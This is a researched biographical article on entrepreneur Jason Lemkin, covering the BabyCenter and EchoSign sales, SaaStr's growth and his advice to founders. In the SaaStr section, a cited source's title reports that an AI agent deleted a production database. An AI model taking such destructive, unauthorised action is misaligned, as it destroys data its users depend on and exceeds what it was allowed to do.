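# Jason Lemkin: EchoSign, SaaStr and a career in software as a service

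## Law, BabyCenter and a battery company, 1991 to 2005

Jason Lemkin is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded EchoSign, an electronic-signature company that Adobe bought in 2011. He is now better known for SaaStr, the blog, community and conference he later built for people who run subscription software companies. Before EchoSign, he was a lawyer, a manager at a website for new parents and the co-founder of a company developing batteries for pacemakers. Most of what is known about those years comes from his own accounts.

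### Subscription software and venture money

Software as a service (SaaS) runs on the seller's servers, and customers subscribe to it instead of buying and installing it. SaaS companies usually give their size as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their current subscriptions. Suppose a company signs $1 million of new subscriptions every year, and 10% of its existing ones lapse each year. Its ARR is $1 million after one year, $1.9 million after two and about $4.1 million after five. A company selling $1 million of boxed software a year would still be taking in $1 million a year. The SaaS company's growth slows as its ARR approaches $10 million, the point at which lapsing subscriptions would cancel out new ones.

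A young company like this pays programmers and salespeople long before subscriptions cover their salaries, and many founders fill the gap with venture capital. A venture capital fund pools money from investors called limited partners, and a general partner runs the fund and chooses which young private companies to buy shares in. Investors and founders first agree on the "pre-money" valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. If investors put $3 million into a company with a pre-money valuation of $7 million, they own 30% of it. They write the terms into a term sheet, and the investors keep checking the company's accounts, customers and managers until the deal closes. In SaaStr's *How a venture financing can implode post term sheet*, Lemkin estimates that 99% of venture term sheets are non-binding, so either side can still withdraw.

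Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so investors mostly get their money back when the company lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO) or a bigger company buys it. The buyer may pay in cash or in its own shares, and Lemkin has been through both kinds of sale.

### Three years as a start-up lawyer

Lemkin grew up in Los Angeles and, by his own account, was a "washed-out programmer" by the time he was 15. He studied economics and government at Harvard and graduated in 1991, he recalled in an interview published as *Towards Paperless Contracts* (Mitra, 2009). He found Harvard too aristocratic and wanted to go back west, but first he spent a year in New York as what he calls a junior federal agent, listening to wiretaps and arresting people who made fake driving licences. The buyers, who could not get documents any other way, paid thousands of dollars for them.

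That work led him to law school at Berkeley, where he decided he was more interested in technology. He then spent three years at Venture Law Group, a firm that worked for start-ups. The companies he incorporated there included BabyCenter, a San Francisco website with articles, discussion and a shop for expectant and new parents.

### BabyCenter and eToys

Lemkin joined BabyCenter in corporate development about a year after its founding, and his job was largely to raise money. He told Mitra that he was most valuable as a sounding board for the founders, who had known him before the company existed. The dates of the move are slightly unclear, because *Jason Lemkin*, in the investor directory NFX, lists him at Venture Law Group from 1996 to 1999 and at BabyCenter from 1997 to 2000, while he describes one job following the other.

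In April 1999 the founders, Matt Glickman and Mark Selcow, were deep in talks with internet and media companies about an investment, not a sale, to prepare BabyCenter for its own IPO, according to *BabyCenter*, a Stanford business school case (Harpster, Saloner and colleagues, 2000). Then an investor in both BabyCenter and eToys, an online toy shop weeks from its own IPO, proposed that eToys buy BabyCenter. Amazon had also made an offer. According to Lemkin, the managers wanted Amazon, but the eToys offer was so lucrative for BabyCenter's investors that they "more or less forced" the managers to take it. The Motley Fool's *Daily Trouble* (1999) also reports that eToys competed with Amazon for BabyCenter and won. The shared investor makes the pressure plausible, though neither the Stanford case nor *Daily Trouble* shows investors overruling anyone.

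eToys announced the merger on April 19, 1999, and the next day put off its $115 million offering, as CNNfn's *eToys delays IPO* (1999) reported. The companies did not publish the terms, but Los Angeles Times' *Merger Plan Likely to Delay EToys Stock Sale* gave one useful number: BabyCenter's shareholders would own about 15% of the combined company.

Lemkin told Mitra that the price for BabyCenter was "almost $1billion", and in a later post on SaaStr he wrote "$900 million on paper". eToys paid in shares, so the price depends on the date used to value them. The Motley Fool counted 18.7 million eToys shares issued or reserved for BabyCenter's owners. The table shows that number multiplied by the share price at several dates. The planned price comes from InternetNews' *Etoys IPO Tops Upcoming List of Offerings*, the first-day prices from the encyclopedia entry *eToys Inc* and the July price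 from The Motley Fool. The last row uses ABC News' *The Rise and Fall of eToys*, which put the shares 70% below their $84 peak at the start of 2000.

| Date | eToys share price | Value of 18.7 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999, planned IPO price | $10 to $12 | $187 million to $224 million |
| May 20, 1999, actual IPO price | $20 | $374 million |
| May 20, 1999, close of first day | about $76.50 | $1.43 billion |
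| July 22, 1999, three weeks after the deal closed | $36.75 | $687 million |
| Start of 2000 | about $25 | about $470 million |

Lemkin's $900 million is a fair estimate of what the deal was worth in the early summer of 1999. It corresponds to an eToys share price of about $48, which the stock passed as it fell between May and July. But when the deal was agreed in April, eToys shares did not yet have a market price. At the price eToys was planning for its IPO, BabyCenter came to around $200 million, and the press later gave the purchase price as $190 million.

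He recalled BabyCenter's revenue as "a good $2 million", which looks low. InternetNews reported eToys' sales for the year to March 1999 as $30 million without BabyCenter and $34.7 million with it, a difference of about $4.7 million.

The shares later lost even the value they had in 2000. eToys failed to deliver many orders on time at Christmas 1999, spent heavily on its own warehouse for the following Christmas, and then sold less than planned. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2001, and InternetNews' *eToys Files Chapter 11* reported the company's statement that its common stock had no value. Lemkin recalled in 2009 that he had not understood at the time how a company could take in $300 million and go bankrupt in the same year. The actual figure was lower. E-Commerce Times' *eToys at the Crossroads* gives sales of $151 million for the year to March 2000, the last full financial year before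 the collapse.

BabyCenter survived. Lemkin says that he and others scraped together a group of investors to buy it back, but eToys wanted cash immediately and sold it to Johnson & Johnson, already a BabyCenter customer. InternetNews' *eToys Sells BabyCenter* put the price, which didn't include the online shop, at $10 million in cash, about 1% of the $900 million. Lemkin remembers planning to buy the site "out of bankruptcy", but eToys sold it about a week before filing. In 2009 he guessed that BabyCenter had become a $100 million business under its new owner.

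He calls the sale to eToys a plain mistake, though its cost can't be calculated without the terms of Amazon's offer. He drew two lessons from it. One is that a seller who accepts shares is investing in the buyer, and should examine the buyer's books as hard as the buyer examines the seller's, which he calls two-way diligence. He says he did not understand at the time what it meant for a public company to have less than twelve months of cash left. The other is that founders, managers and investors can want different things from the same sale, so a founder should know from the first day how each of them gets paid.

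### NanoGram Devices

After BabyCenter, Lemkin worked briefly at a small consulting firm with one of his future EchoSign co-founders. Late in 2001 venture capitalists recruited him to NeoPhotonics, which made optical films for communication networks and had an affiliate, NanoGram Corp., that held its patents. His job was to find other markets for the technology. He told Mitra that he helped raise $35 million for the telecom business, which had no revenue, and then built his own company around the technology's use in batteries. He says NeoPhotonics had tried to sell the battery technology for $50,000 and found no buyer.

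The technology was laser pyrolysis, in which a laser heats a stream of chemicals until they break down into an extremely fine powder. The powder goes into the cathode, one of the battery's two electrodes. The aim was a smaller, longer-lasting battery for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which require another operation when the battery runs out. Braunschweig reported in *NanoGram Gets a Charge from $9.2M* that NeoPhotonics, its affiliate and an unnamed device maker had already put three years of research into the battery before NanoGram Devices became a separate company in December 2002.

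Raising the money took eight months, but the investors withdrew after signing the term sheet and before closing. Lemkin gives his fullest account in SaaStr's *Have You Ever Made a Very Risky Investment That Paid Off*. The chief operating officer he had recruited had pulled out. Lemkin concedes that this was a legitimate reason for the investors to leave, and that he was at fault for hiring the man. The company had nine employees, owed about $250,000 and could not make payroll. He told Mitra that he covered two payrolls himself.

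He says he had 11 days. In that time customers agreed to buy $6 million of product, the company got prototypes built and shipped, and it closed a $3 million deal with its main manufacturing partner. Lemkin persuaded a contract manufacturer in Canada to make the prototypes for free on the promise of later business. The 2009 interview gives the length of the crisis as "about four weeks", which may include time spent negotiating and closing the new deal.

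The investors came back but cut the pre-money valuation from $7 million to an effective $2 million, and the founders gave back half their stock. Lemkin also had to sign a $750,000 promissory note with full recourse, so the holder could go after everything he owned, including his house. He puts the note at 30 to 50 times his family's liquid savings, which implies savings of $15,000 to $25,000. He now calls signing it "a terrible idea".

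Lemkin, then president, gave a more positive account in Semiconductor Digest's *NanoGram Devices completes $9.2M first round* (2003), saying that investors had wanted to put in more than the roughly $8 million the company first sought. Both accounts can be true, since a lower price tends to attract investors. The same announcement named Ken Westrick, a former head of the optics company New Focus, as chief executive.

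Wilson Greatbatch Technologies, a large maker of batteries and parts for implanted devices, bought the company on March 16, 2004. Lemkin always gives the price as $50 million in cash, but Wilson Greatbatch Technologies (2004) announced $45 million. Wilson Greatbatch Technologies' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists the same price plus $0.7 million in transaction costs. Lemkin's figure is about a tenth too high, though he may have rounded up.

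Lemkin also gives different figures for the time it took to reach the sale, 12.5 months on SaaStr and 15 months to Mitra. TwentyThree's promotional biography, *Startup Grind Hosts Jason Lemkin*, gives 13. These figures probably count the same events in different ways. The sale was completed 15 months after the spin-out in December 2002 and a little over 13 months after the funding round closed. The 12.5 months would fit a count from the spin-out to December 2003, the sale date Lemkin gives on SaaStr.

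Lemkin told Mitra that the company had signed $10 million in customer contracts, but the figure on SaaStr is $6 million. Hardly any of this seems to have become revenue before the sale. In its annual report, Wilson Greatbatch Technologies recalculated its 2003 results as if it had owned NanoGram Devices all year, and its sales were still exactly $216.365 million. The business it bought had no inventory and no unpaid customer bills on its books. Wilson Greatbatch had paid for five patents, licences to 28 more and a research team, and it expected the purchase to add $6 million to $7 million to its costs in 2004.

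By early 2005 the buyer had built 1,000 of the new batteries for final testing and planned to ship the first to St. Jude, a pacemaker manufacturer, according to The Gray Sheet's *Wilson Greatbatch readies nanobattery*. Neurotech Reports' *New Competition in Neurostimulator Battery Market* later reported that the acquisition contributed to the manufacturing process for an improved cathode.

Lemkin says the investors made a 400% return in 14 months. That fits if the whole $9.2 million came in at the $2 million valuation, since the company would have been worth $11.2 million after the round and it sold for $45 million, four times as much. At the original $7 million valuation, they would have made 2.8 times their money. The lower valuation also raised their share of the company from about 57% to 82%, at the founders' expense. Even so, none of them came to the closing dinner, because the gain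 was too small in absolute terms to interest them.

It left him with an unsentimental view of venture capitalists. He told Mitra that they are financiers, and that a founder who believes everyone is on the same team will end up frustrated. He still thinks start-ups need them, because someone has to provide risk capital in stages. But an investor with many companies can survive losing one, while its founder may have staked a house on it.

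Lemkin left NanoGram Devices 13 days after its sale closed and took nine months off. It was the first of the two companies he founded, and he has since ruled out starting a third from scratch. He then became, nominally, an entrepreneur-in-residence at Storm Ventures, a venture firm that later backed EchoSign. A friend badly wanted to start a company. The two of them worked through several ideas, and in the spring of 2005 they built a prototype for signing contracts online.

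## EchoSign and the sale to Adobe, 2005 to 2012

EchoSign sent contracts for signature over the web, kept track of who had signed and filed the finished copies. US law had recognised electronic signatures since 2000, but few companies used them. Sramana Mitra's *Deal Radar 2008* (2008) put the electronic-signature market at possibly under $30 million, compared with $500 million for electronic faxing.

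### From fax to browser

The first version was largely a fax service. According to the March launch announcement (EchoSign, 2006), a user emailed an agreement through the website. The recipient printed it, signed it by hand and faxed it back with EchoSign's cover sheet. The software turned the fax into a PDF, emailed copies to both sides and stored one in their accounts. Electronic signing was optional.

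Lemkin told Mitra in early 2009 that about 90% of customers now signed in the browser rather than by fax. They typed their name and initials, which took about 30 seconds. EchoSign didn't try to capture a handwritten signature, because Lemkin wanted the simplest method that was legally binding. Anyone uncomfortable with typing a signature could still fax the contract back.

EchoSign suited high volumes of routine contracts. Lemkin's example was a customer who had more or less decided to buy three wireless lines from British Telecom and only needed to sign. Most EchoSign users worked in sales.

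The 2006 announcement named Jeff Zwelling as president and co-founder. Lemkin was chief executive. He mentioned co-founders, in the plural, to Mitra, but *Deal Radar 2008* credits him alone with founding the company.

### Six customers and half the money gone

The founders paid for the prototype themselves in 2005. They had planned to find very small businesses through Google search ads, but the ads brought in little, and the businesses that needed the product were larger. Those customers cared more about whether the service would be running in the last hour of the quarter than about a slick web page. Lemkin told Mitra that the company had to build hundreds of workflows and handle thousands of unusual cases before it could win a single customer.

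That required outside money, and Storm Ventures invested $2 million late in 2005. Lemkin recalled in SaaStr (2019) that EchoSign launched publicly on January 1, 2006 with a post on TechCrunch, then a small technology blog. He said in Growth Everywhere's *The Sales Process that Grew EchoSign to $100M in Revenues* (2016) that the launch had no clear prices and the wrong marketing message. Early customers paid about $10 a month, which the team called beer money.

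After six months EchoSign had six customers and had spent half of the $2 million. Some employees quit. (Lemkin gave Growth Everywhere a higher figure, ten customers in the first quarter.) He thought that either the business was hopeless or these six needed the product badly enough to take a risk on it, and thousands of others would follow. The first customer ran a debt-consolidation business with 100 salespeople who worked from home. She had never met any of them, and the equivalent of the whole team left twice a year. She needed to get contracts signed fast and see which ones were still unsigned. Lemkin decided that big companies had the same problem, but less severely.

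Lemkin's guess was based on a sample of six, and he admits that quitting may have been the right choice for many people. He also had an unusually patient investor, who had known him for years and made money with him before.

### British Telecom, Salesforce and word of mouth

EchoSign won its first big customer, BT, partly by luck. In 2006 EchoSign won a contest at an event for 50 promising Silicon Valley start-ups, and BT's US representative was there. BT sold in high volume, but its contracting process was slow. According to Lemkin, EchoSign cut the time from quote to signed contract from two weeks to just under an hour, and used what it learned from BT to improve the product quickly.

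The volume at BT is less certain. Lemkin said in early 2009 that BT alone closed $200 million of new contracts a month through EchoSign. A year earlier, in a joint announcement with the sales-software company Salesforce, EchoSign had reported more than $100 million a month across all its customers. The two figures can both be right only if EchoSign's total volume at least doubled in about a year, which is possible because the number of users was growing faster than that.

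Soon after winning BT, EchoSign committed early to AppExchange, Salesforce's store for add-on software. Salespeople who kept their customer records in Salesforce could send a contract and file the signed copy without leaving it. Lemkin told Mitra that this commitment took a long time to produce results and that Salesforce did not introduce EchoSign to its own customers at first. He reasoned that a company that has sold Citibank a contract worth millions doesn't want to bring in a start-up with seven employees. By January 2008 the two companies had more than 60 customers in common, and Lemkin said that by early 2009 Salesforce was sending EchoSign leads.

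Word of mouth took even longer. Each contract introduced EchoSign to someone at another company, who might then become a customer. But Lemkin told Growth Everywhere that a paying customer took about eight months to produce another one. Because EchoSign started with ten customers, this had almost no effect for the first year and a half. After about two years, referrals and repeat exposure brought in most of the revenue.

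In the meantime Lemkin looked after the few customers he had and sold to large companies himself. He says he won Google with a cold call. He could not make 50 calls a day to small firms, even when the company was close to failing.

| Date | Customers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | over 500 organisations | 150,000 |
| January 2008 | not given | 175,000 |
| October 2008 | 8,000 | 500,000 |
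| July 2011 | "thousands of companies" | over 3 million |

The jump from 500 organisations to 8,000 customers in a year probably came partly from a change in what EchoSign counted. The number of users, a more consistent measure, slightly more than tripled in the same period.

At the end of 2008, prices ranged from $13 a month for the simplest version to $30 a month per user for large companies, with an average of about $25. If each of the 8,000 customers had paid for one user, revenue would have been $2.4 million a year. Lemkin said at the time only that it was in the millions. Small and medium-sized businesses supplied 55% of revenue, large companies 30% and very small offices 15%. A small business took about 15 days to sign up, because the president, head of sales and lawyer were often the same person, while a large company could take nine months.

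The money from the first round lasted until September 2007. The next month EchoSign (2007) announced a second round of $6 million. Emergence Capital led it, and Storm Ventures took part. Lemkin later told Mitra the round was $5.5 million. Sources also differ on the first round, which *Deal Radar 2008* puts at $2.5 million, so the total was between $7.5 million and $8.5 million. By early 2009 EchoSign had spent less than half of the second round, and Lemkin hoped never to raise another.

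### What Adobe paid

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop and the PDF format, completed its purchase of EchoSign on July 15, 2011. Three days later Adobe (2011) announced that EchoSign had more than three million users and would join its online services for sending files, building forms and creating PDFs. The founders and all full-time employees moved to Adobe. Olivarez-Giles reported in *Adobe buys e-signature company EchoSign* that neither company had disclosed the price.

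People usually say that Adobe paid $400 million for EchoSign. That figure appears without a source in *This VC who sold his last startup for $400 million* (2016), a Business Insider article about Lemkin's new investment fund. It cannot be correct, because Adobe's annual report for the year to December 2, 2011 put the combined price of all six companies Adobe bought that year at about $281.0 million. Adobe issued no shares for them, so there was no separate stock payment to add.

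Adobe's quarterly reports narrow the price down much further. A buyer records the acquired company's identifiable assets, such as technology and customer contracts, and records the rest of the price as goodwill, so goodwill alone understates the price. The table compares Adobe's *Form 10-Q* (2011) for the period to June 3 with its *Form 10-Q* (2011) for the period to September 2. EchoSign is the only purchase Adobe listed as completed between those dates.

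| In millions of dollars | June 3, 2011 | September 2, 2011 | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 3,693.5 | 3,740.2 | 46.7 |
| Purchased technology, customer contracts and similar assets | 424.2 | 419.8 | 22.6, after adding back 27.0 of amortisation |
| Cash paid for acquisitions since December 2010 | 36.6 | 107.1 | 70.5 |

The first two additions total about $69 million, close to the $70.5 million in cash. The match is rough because exchange rates affect these balances and Adobe buys some technology separately. Still, two different parts of the accounts suggest a price of around $70 million.

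The cash figure excludes any cash EchoSign held, which Adobe would have paid for and received back. If EchoSign still had a few million dollars, the full price was perhaps $75 million. Adobe also took on some stock options and share awards through its acquisitions that year, which would have added only about $8 million even if each had been worth a whole Adobe share.

The sale could still have been "nine-figure", as Mercury's *Jason Lemkin turns blunders into boons* calls it, if Adobe also promised roughly $25 million in bonuses to employees who stayed, bringing the total to $100 million. Buyers often promise such bonuses, which accountants treat as pay and not as part of the purchase price. The filings neither show nor rule out bonuses of that size, but a total of $400 million is far higher than the filings could support. The same Business Insider article says that Adobe's whole document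 business was on pace for nearly $400 million of revenue in 2016, so the writer may have confused the two numbers.

### How big EchoSign was

Mercury also says that EchoSign had passed $100 million in annual revenue by 2011. But on the fourth anniversary of the sale, Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that EchoSign's annual recurring revenue was less than $20 million at the time of the acquisition and reached $20 million "not so long after the deal closed".

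The lower figure also fits what he had said earlier. Mercury reports that EchoSign grew 120% a year before the sale. At that rate, the $2.4 million estimated above for the end of 2008 would have grown to about $5.3 million at the end of 2009, $11.6 million at the end of 2010 and $17 million by the middle of 2011. To reach $100 million by then at the same rate, EchoSign would have needed about $14 million at the end of 2008, nearly half of *Deal Radar 2008*'s estimate of the entire market.

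The $100 million figure seems to belong to Adobe rather than to the start-up. In the Growth Everywhere interview, recorded in 2014, Lemkin said he had taken "that business" from zero to $144 million of recurring revenue by the end of 2013. He told the story of EchoSign's founding and his time at Adobe as one, which may explain how the number became attached to the start-up. The Org's *Jason M. Lemkin*, a version of his standard biography, credits him with the growth of EchoSign and Adobe Document Services together. EchoSign probably did pass $100 million by itself eventually. In January 2019 Lemkin wrote that the product, by then renamed Adobe Sign, had "a healthy nine-figures in ARR".

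### Ten times the money

As a general rule, Lemkin thinks founders should at least consider an offer worth ten times the venture capital they have raised, because at that price everyone makes money. Suppose investors have put in $7.5 million and own half the company. A sale at $75 million returns them five times their money and leaves $37.5 million for the founders and employees. He would turn down a lower offer if the company is doing well.

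Lemkin says the EchoSign sale met the rule. If the company had raised $7.5 million, the threshold of ten times that amount was $75 million, about what Adobe seems to have paid. If it had raised $8.5 million, the threshold was $85 million, and the sale would have fallen a little short unless he counted payments to staff. NanoGram Devices, his battery company, would have failed the test because it sold for about five times the $9.2 million it had raised.

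Lemkin had other reasons to sell. He thought the price had reached a "local maximum", meaning that no one would offer more for a while even if revenue kept growing on schedule. Two big technology companies had told him that if he didn't sell, they would buy or invest in a competitor. He was also tired after five years, though he calls this a contributing factor, not a major one.

By 2015 he was warning founders against selling for several of these reasons. He advised tired founders to hire a chief operating officer or another strong executive instead. He argued that threats from big companies matter little once a start-up has about $10 million of ARR, which he calls initial scale, because rivals can no longer kill it. EchoSign had passed that point before the sale. He still accepted one argument for taking a good offer, that it may not come back. At Adobe, the boss of the executive behind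 the deal had left before it closed, and a new boss could easily have had other priorities.

### The sale he would not make again

In the 2015 post Lemkin still listed both good and bad results. Growth had sped up for 18 months after the sale, with the same team and more resources, and he concluded that he should have spent more on the business earlier. Buyers had also begun to pay two to five times as much for each dollar of a SaaS company's revenue, which he wrote almost no one had predicted. That increase would have turned a price of $75 million into $150 million to $375 million.

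Lemkin later judged the sale more harshly, telling Mercury that if he had known how large software companies could become, he would not have sold "for any amount of money". Mercury calls the sale the biggest mistake of his entrepreneurial career. He also felt he had let his team down.

*Deal Radar 2008* had named DocuSign as a direct competitor of EchoSign. DocuSign went public in April 2018 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, about 60 times the likely price of EchoSign. That gap overstates what Lemkin personally gave up by selling. DocuSign's largest shareholders at the listing were venture capital firms and a former chief executive, and none of its founders still had a major stake. An independent EchoSign would also have had to raise much more money and compete with DocuSign for the seven years between the sale and DocuSign's listing.

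The growth after the sale is better evidence that he sold early, since it happened to his own product under his own team, but the team had Adobe's money and name behind it. Lemkin is probably right that EchoSign would have survived without Adobe and been worth more a few years later, though it is much less clear whether it would have become another DocuSign.

### Inside Adobe

Lemkin became a vice president at Adobe, in charge of what he calls web business services. His accounts of how long he stayed don't fully agree. Mercury says he worked there for a year, which means he left in the summer of 2012. He told Mercury that he wrote about 100 blog posts while he was there and published the first on the day he left, and he dates SaaStr's first posts to 2012. But in the Growth Everywhere interview, he said he started sharing what he had learned while still at Adobe, as far as the company allowed.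 He also counted revenue up to the end of 2013 as part of his own journey, but if he left in 2012, more than a year of that growth came after his departure.

Adobe kept the product but eventually dropped the EchoSign name. In 2015 it moved EchoSign into Document Cloud, a new group of services, and gave it a long name that Lemkin cited only approximately. The product later became Adobe Sign, and then Adobe Acrobat Sign. Lemkin understood the marketing logic, but pointed out that Adobe had kept the name Photoshop and Microsoft had kept PowerPoint. He cared about the change more than he had expected. He wrote that people had used the product more than 100 million times as EchoSign, and that soon no one would remember the brand. The old web address still worked for at least a while.

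## SaaStr as blog, community and conference, 2012 to 2026

Lemkin told Mercury that he wrote roughly 100 posts while at Adobe but held them back because the company's content team would have had to approve them. He says he did share lessons before he left, and these may have been his answers on Quora, a question-and-answer site. The newsletter StrictlyVC reported in 2016 that he had gained his audience through the blog and his Quora answers.

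SaaStr's premise was that founders learn more from other people's mistakes than from their successes. Early posts covered private SaaS companies that lied about their revenue and start-up teams that were less agile than they believed. Lemkin says he was the first of a group of founders, including those of Yammer, Box and Bill.com, to sell his company successfully, so he could talk about what had gone wrong while they were still running theirs. He told Mercury, "The only thing I truly know is what I screwed up," and he counts the sale of EchoSign among his mistakes.

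In the 2014 interview with Growth Everywhere, Lemkin claimed half a million readers a month. In 2026 Ontargetish's *SaaStr's AI agent deleted production database* put the blog's readership at more than 800,000, without giving a source. If both numbers are roughly right, readership grew by about 60% in twelve years. SaaStr counted more than 1,000 new posts on the blog in 2025, nearly three a day.

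SaaStr's podcast started in 2016. The directory Play Podcasts listed 471 episodes by June 2026, but it probably lists only part of the run, because SaaStr numbered *AI + B2B in 2026*, a talk recorded in December 2025, as 835. Lemkin also discusses the week's technology news with the investors Harry Stebbings and Rory O'Driscoll, and they made 37 episodes in 2025.

Lemkin wrote a book, *From Impossible to Inevitable*, with the sales writer Aaron Ross. SaaStr advertises it as a "#1 Bestselling Book", without naming the list, in the menu above *Looking Back on a Few Investments I Shouldn’t Have Made* (2026). The title uses Lemkin's names for stages of growth. He calls getting from ten customers to $1 million of ARR "basically Impossible" and success after $10 million "Inevitable".

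### From one stage to three days

The first SaaStr Annual, in 2015, lasted one day and had a single track of talks. StrictlyVC put attendance in 2016 at more than 5,000. For March 2020, SaaStr planned at least seven stages over three days, according to SaaStr (2020). SaaSworthy reported that SaaStr postponed the event when county officials discouraged large gatherings because of the coronavirus.

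It held a summit on Zoom in April instead, and more than 16,000 people registered. Lemkin concluded that the summit would have been just as good with 60% of the talks. The 2020 Annual eventually took place online on September 2 and 3. On its event page, SaaStr (2020) advertises more than 50,000 "Cloud and SaaS experts", which may describe the whole community rather than the people who watched.

Mercury's profile gives the highest attendance figure for an in-person SaaStr conference, more than 12,000 "this year". The profile is undated but probably from 2022, because Lemkin says in it that SaaStr has been sharing mistakes "for a decade" and dismisses a slump in start-up funding as "just a pullback".

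SaaStr has also held events in Europe. In *5 lessons from the SaaStr 2020 virtual event*, Kåver (2020) mentions attending SaaStr Europa in 2019. A more recent London event was much smaller than the Californian one, with 25 sessions and hundreds of attendees, according to Salesforce's *SaaStr events run on agentic support*.

The 2026 Annual was held in San Mateo in May. The organiser's own attendance figure is 10,000 (SaaStr, 2026), which may be too high. Ontargetish's *SaaStr AI Annual 2026* reported 2,548 registrations, 1,800 of them paid, about three weeks before the event, and expected the total to double and perhaps pass 5,000. Registrations would have had to nearly quadruple in those three weeks to reach 10,000, though the organiser's figure might include sponsors' staff and speakers.

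The size of the 2025 event is harder to establish. Before the 2026 event, SaaStr described it as running at "132% of" the previous year, a 32% rise, but also as "+132%", which would mean it had more than doubled. SaaStr also mentioned growth of "32% net" in the same post, so the smaller rise is more likely. If 10,000 people came in 2026, that suggests about 7,600 in 2025.

### Who pays for it

Most of SaaStr's content is free, and the company earns its money mainly from the conference. Software companies pay to sponsor it because potential customers attend. Salesforce reports 150 sponsors for the Annual and an average deal of about $85,000. If that average holds for all of them, sponsorship brings in about $12.8 million, nearly two-thirds of the roughly $20 million in total revenue that Lemkin (2026) expected for the year. Tickets, other events and podcast advertising also bring in money.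 The SaaStr Fund, Lemkin's venture capital firm, is a separate business.

This makes SaaStr depend on other companies' marketing budgets, which shifted abruptly. Lemkin (2026), in *Yes, SaaStr AI Annual 2026 Crushed It*, counted 78 sponsors in the larger packages, of which only 15 had also sponsored in 2025. Another 48 sponsors from 2025 had not come back. SaaStr must therefore have had 63 such sponsors in 2025, and it lost about three-quarters of them but still finished with 24% more.

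Of the 48 sponsors that left, 40 were older software or service companies. Lemkin says they were growing more slowly, had cut their events budgets or had lost their marketing chiefs. Most of the new sponsors sold AI products, and they paid $50,000 to $250,000 each.

Revenue had been falling before that. SaaStr says its revenue growth went from minus 19% to plus 47%. If both are full-year changes, revenue of $20 million in 2026 would mean about $13.6 million in 2025 and $16.8 million in 2024.

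### What he tells founders

Lemkin divides a SaaS company's early life into stages by its annual recurring revenue. He calls the first stage initial traction, when the company has $1 million to $2 million in recurring revenue and is growing 80% to 100% a year. He told Growth Everywhere that at around $1 million, only the founder can reliably sell the product. At about $2 million, a newly hired salesperson can close deals too, and the company gets back more than a dollar for each dollar it spends on selling.

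Lemkin thinks it hardly matters how long a company takes to get there. The dangerous period is the growth from there to initial scale, at about $10 million. The company has plenty of customers but too few people to serve them, and losing one important employee can undo months of work. If this lasts five years, he says, the founders will be too exhausted to carry on. On SaaStr he advises keeping cash equal to at least half of ARR during this phase.

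To keep founders going, he suggests they project their growth rate forward to see when help will arrive, which he puts at "probably 18 months". That estimate is optimistic by his own standards, because a company at $2 million that doubles every year needs two years to reach $8 million and about two years and four months to reach $10 million. At 80% growth, reaching $10 million takes almost three years.

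Lemkin argues for $10 million partly because by then everyone in the company's niche has heard of it, so it can compete for nearly every deal. The rest of his argument is that growth then pays for hiring. A company with $10 million of ARR that grows 80% adds $8 million the following year. SaaS companies typically keep about 80% of revenue after the cost of running the service, which leaves $6.4 million. Lemkin rounds this down to $6 million to spend on people, enough for 30 more employees at $200,000 each. By his estimate, the company may already have 60 to 80.

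His calculation is right, but the money arrives later than he implies. If ARR rises evenly from $10 million to $18 million, it averages $14 million over the year. The company earns $4 million more than it would have at its starting rate, and keeps $3.2 million of that. Some of the cash arrives sooner if customers pay a year in advance. Many companies are losing money, though, and have to cover their losses first. After looking back at about 25 of his investments that had grown well past $10 million, Lemkin wrote in *The Top 10 Mistakes Founders Make After $10m ARR* that far too many founders never control their spending.

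He also argues that founders spend too little on the customers they already have. A company in its first year has no long-standing customers, so a team devoted to keeping customers happy looks like a waste. Two years in, he found that existing customers produced 80% of EchoSign's growth, including upgrades and new customers who came through word of mouth. The effects of neglect can take a long time to show. On SaaStr he warns that companies often don't lose customers until the third year.

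Lemkin advises founders to hire senior executives early and several at a time. He says companies without them stall at about $4 million to $5 million of ARR. Hiring heads of sales, marketing and product one after another takes too long, so he tells founders to do 20 interviews a week. But he also says that one bad senior hire can set a company back six to nine months, and that founders in doubt should keep looking. Following both rules is hard for a company with little cash.

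Lemkin has since also warned founders about stepping back from sales once they have a head of sales. In November 2026, SaaStr's front page carried his estimate that about 66% of founders do this and that it backfires 95% of the time. The percentages are his impressions from watching many companies do it.

All of this assumes that a software company can last a very long time. "You have to think in decades for these customers," Lemkin said in The Mission's *Lessons Learned from a Life in SaaS with Jason Lemkin* (2018), adding that a company will never lose them if it treats them right. On SaaStr he gives the example of Tivo, the maker of video recorders, which he first visited to sell EchoSign in March 2006 and which took almost seven years to become a customer. He tells founders to count early leads that don't close as progress, because some will come back.

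### "Cannot be killed by anything"

Lemkin's best-known claim is that a company at initial scale can't be killed. He made it in a 2013 post and told Growth Everywhere a year later that even Google, Adobe or Salesforce couldn't kill such a company. He has restated the claim several times since, with varying conditions, including in an anniversary post, an answer to a reader's question and an e-book, all published by SaaStr.

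| Version | ARR | Other conditions | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, 2013 | about $10 million | none | "cannot be killed by anything" |
| Anniversary post, January 2019 | $10 million | growth of at least 80%, happy customers | "really can't be killed" |
| Tweet, October 2020 | $10 million | growth of 100%, "maybe even 80%", and net revenue retention of at least 120% | 50% to 99% odds of reaching $100 million |
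| Reader's question, undated | at least $20 million | net revenue retention of at least 100% | "pretty hard to kill" |
| E-book, undated | $25 million to $30 million | none | "unstoppable" |

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year ago. Above 100%, upgrades outweigh cancellations, so the company would grow even without new customers. Retention makes the claim plausible. A rival can win the next deal, but existing customers keep paying, and a large competitor can't easily take thousands of them away at once.

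The argument is weaker when customers stop needing the product. The e-book allows for this, comparing the company to a train that nobody can stop until someone changes how people travel. In 2025 and 2026 many investors decided that AI was causing such a change in business software. SaaStr reported in 2026 that Atlassian's shares had lost about 75% in twelve months and Klaviyo's 58%. ServiceNow's shares fell 26.9% in one day after its October results.

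*When the Market Questions Relevance* (2026) compares this decline with 2016, when LinkedIn and Tableau fell by 43% to 49% on weak forecasts and software shares soon recovered. In 2026, shares of companies whose revenue was growing more than 20% a year had risen, while those of slower-growing companies had fallen. This supports the growth condition Lemkin added in 2019 more than the plain $10 million rule of 2013.

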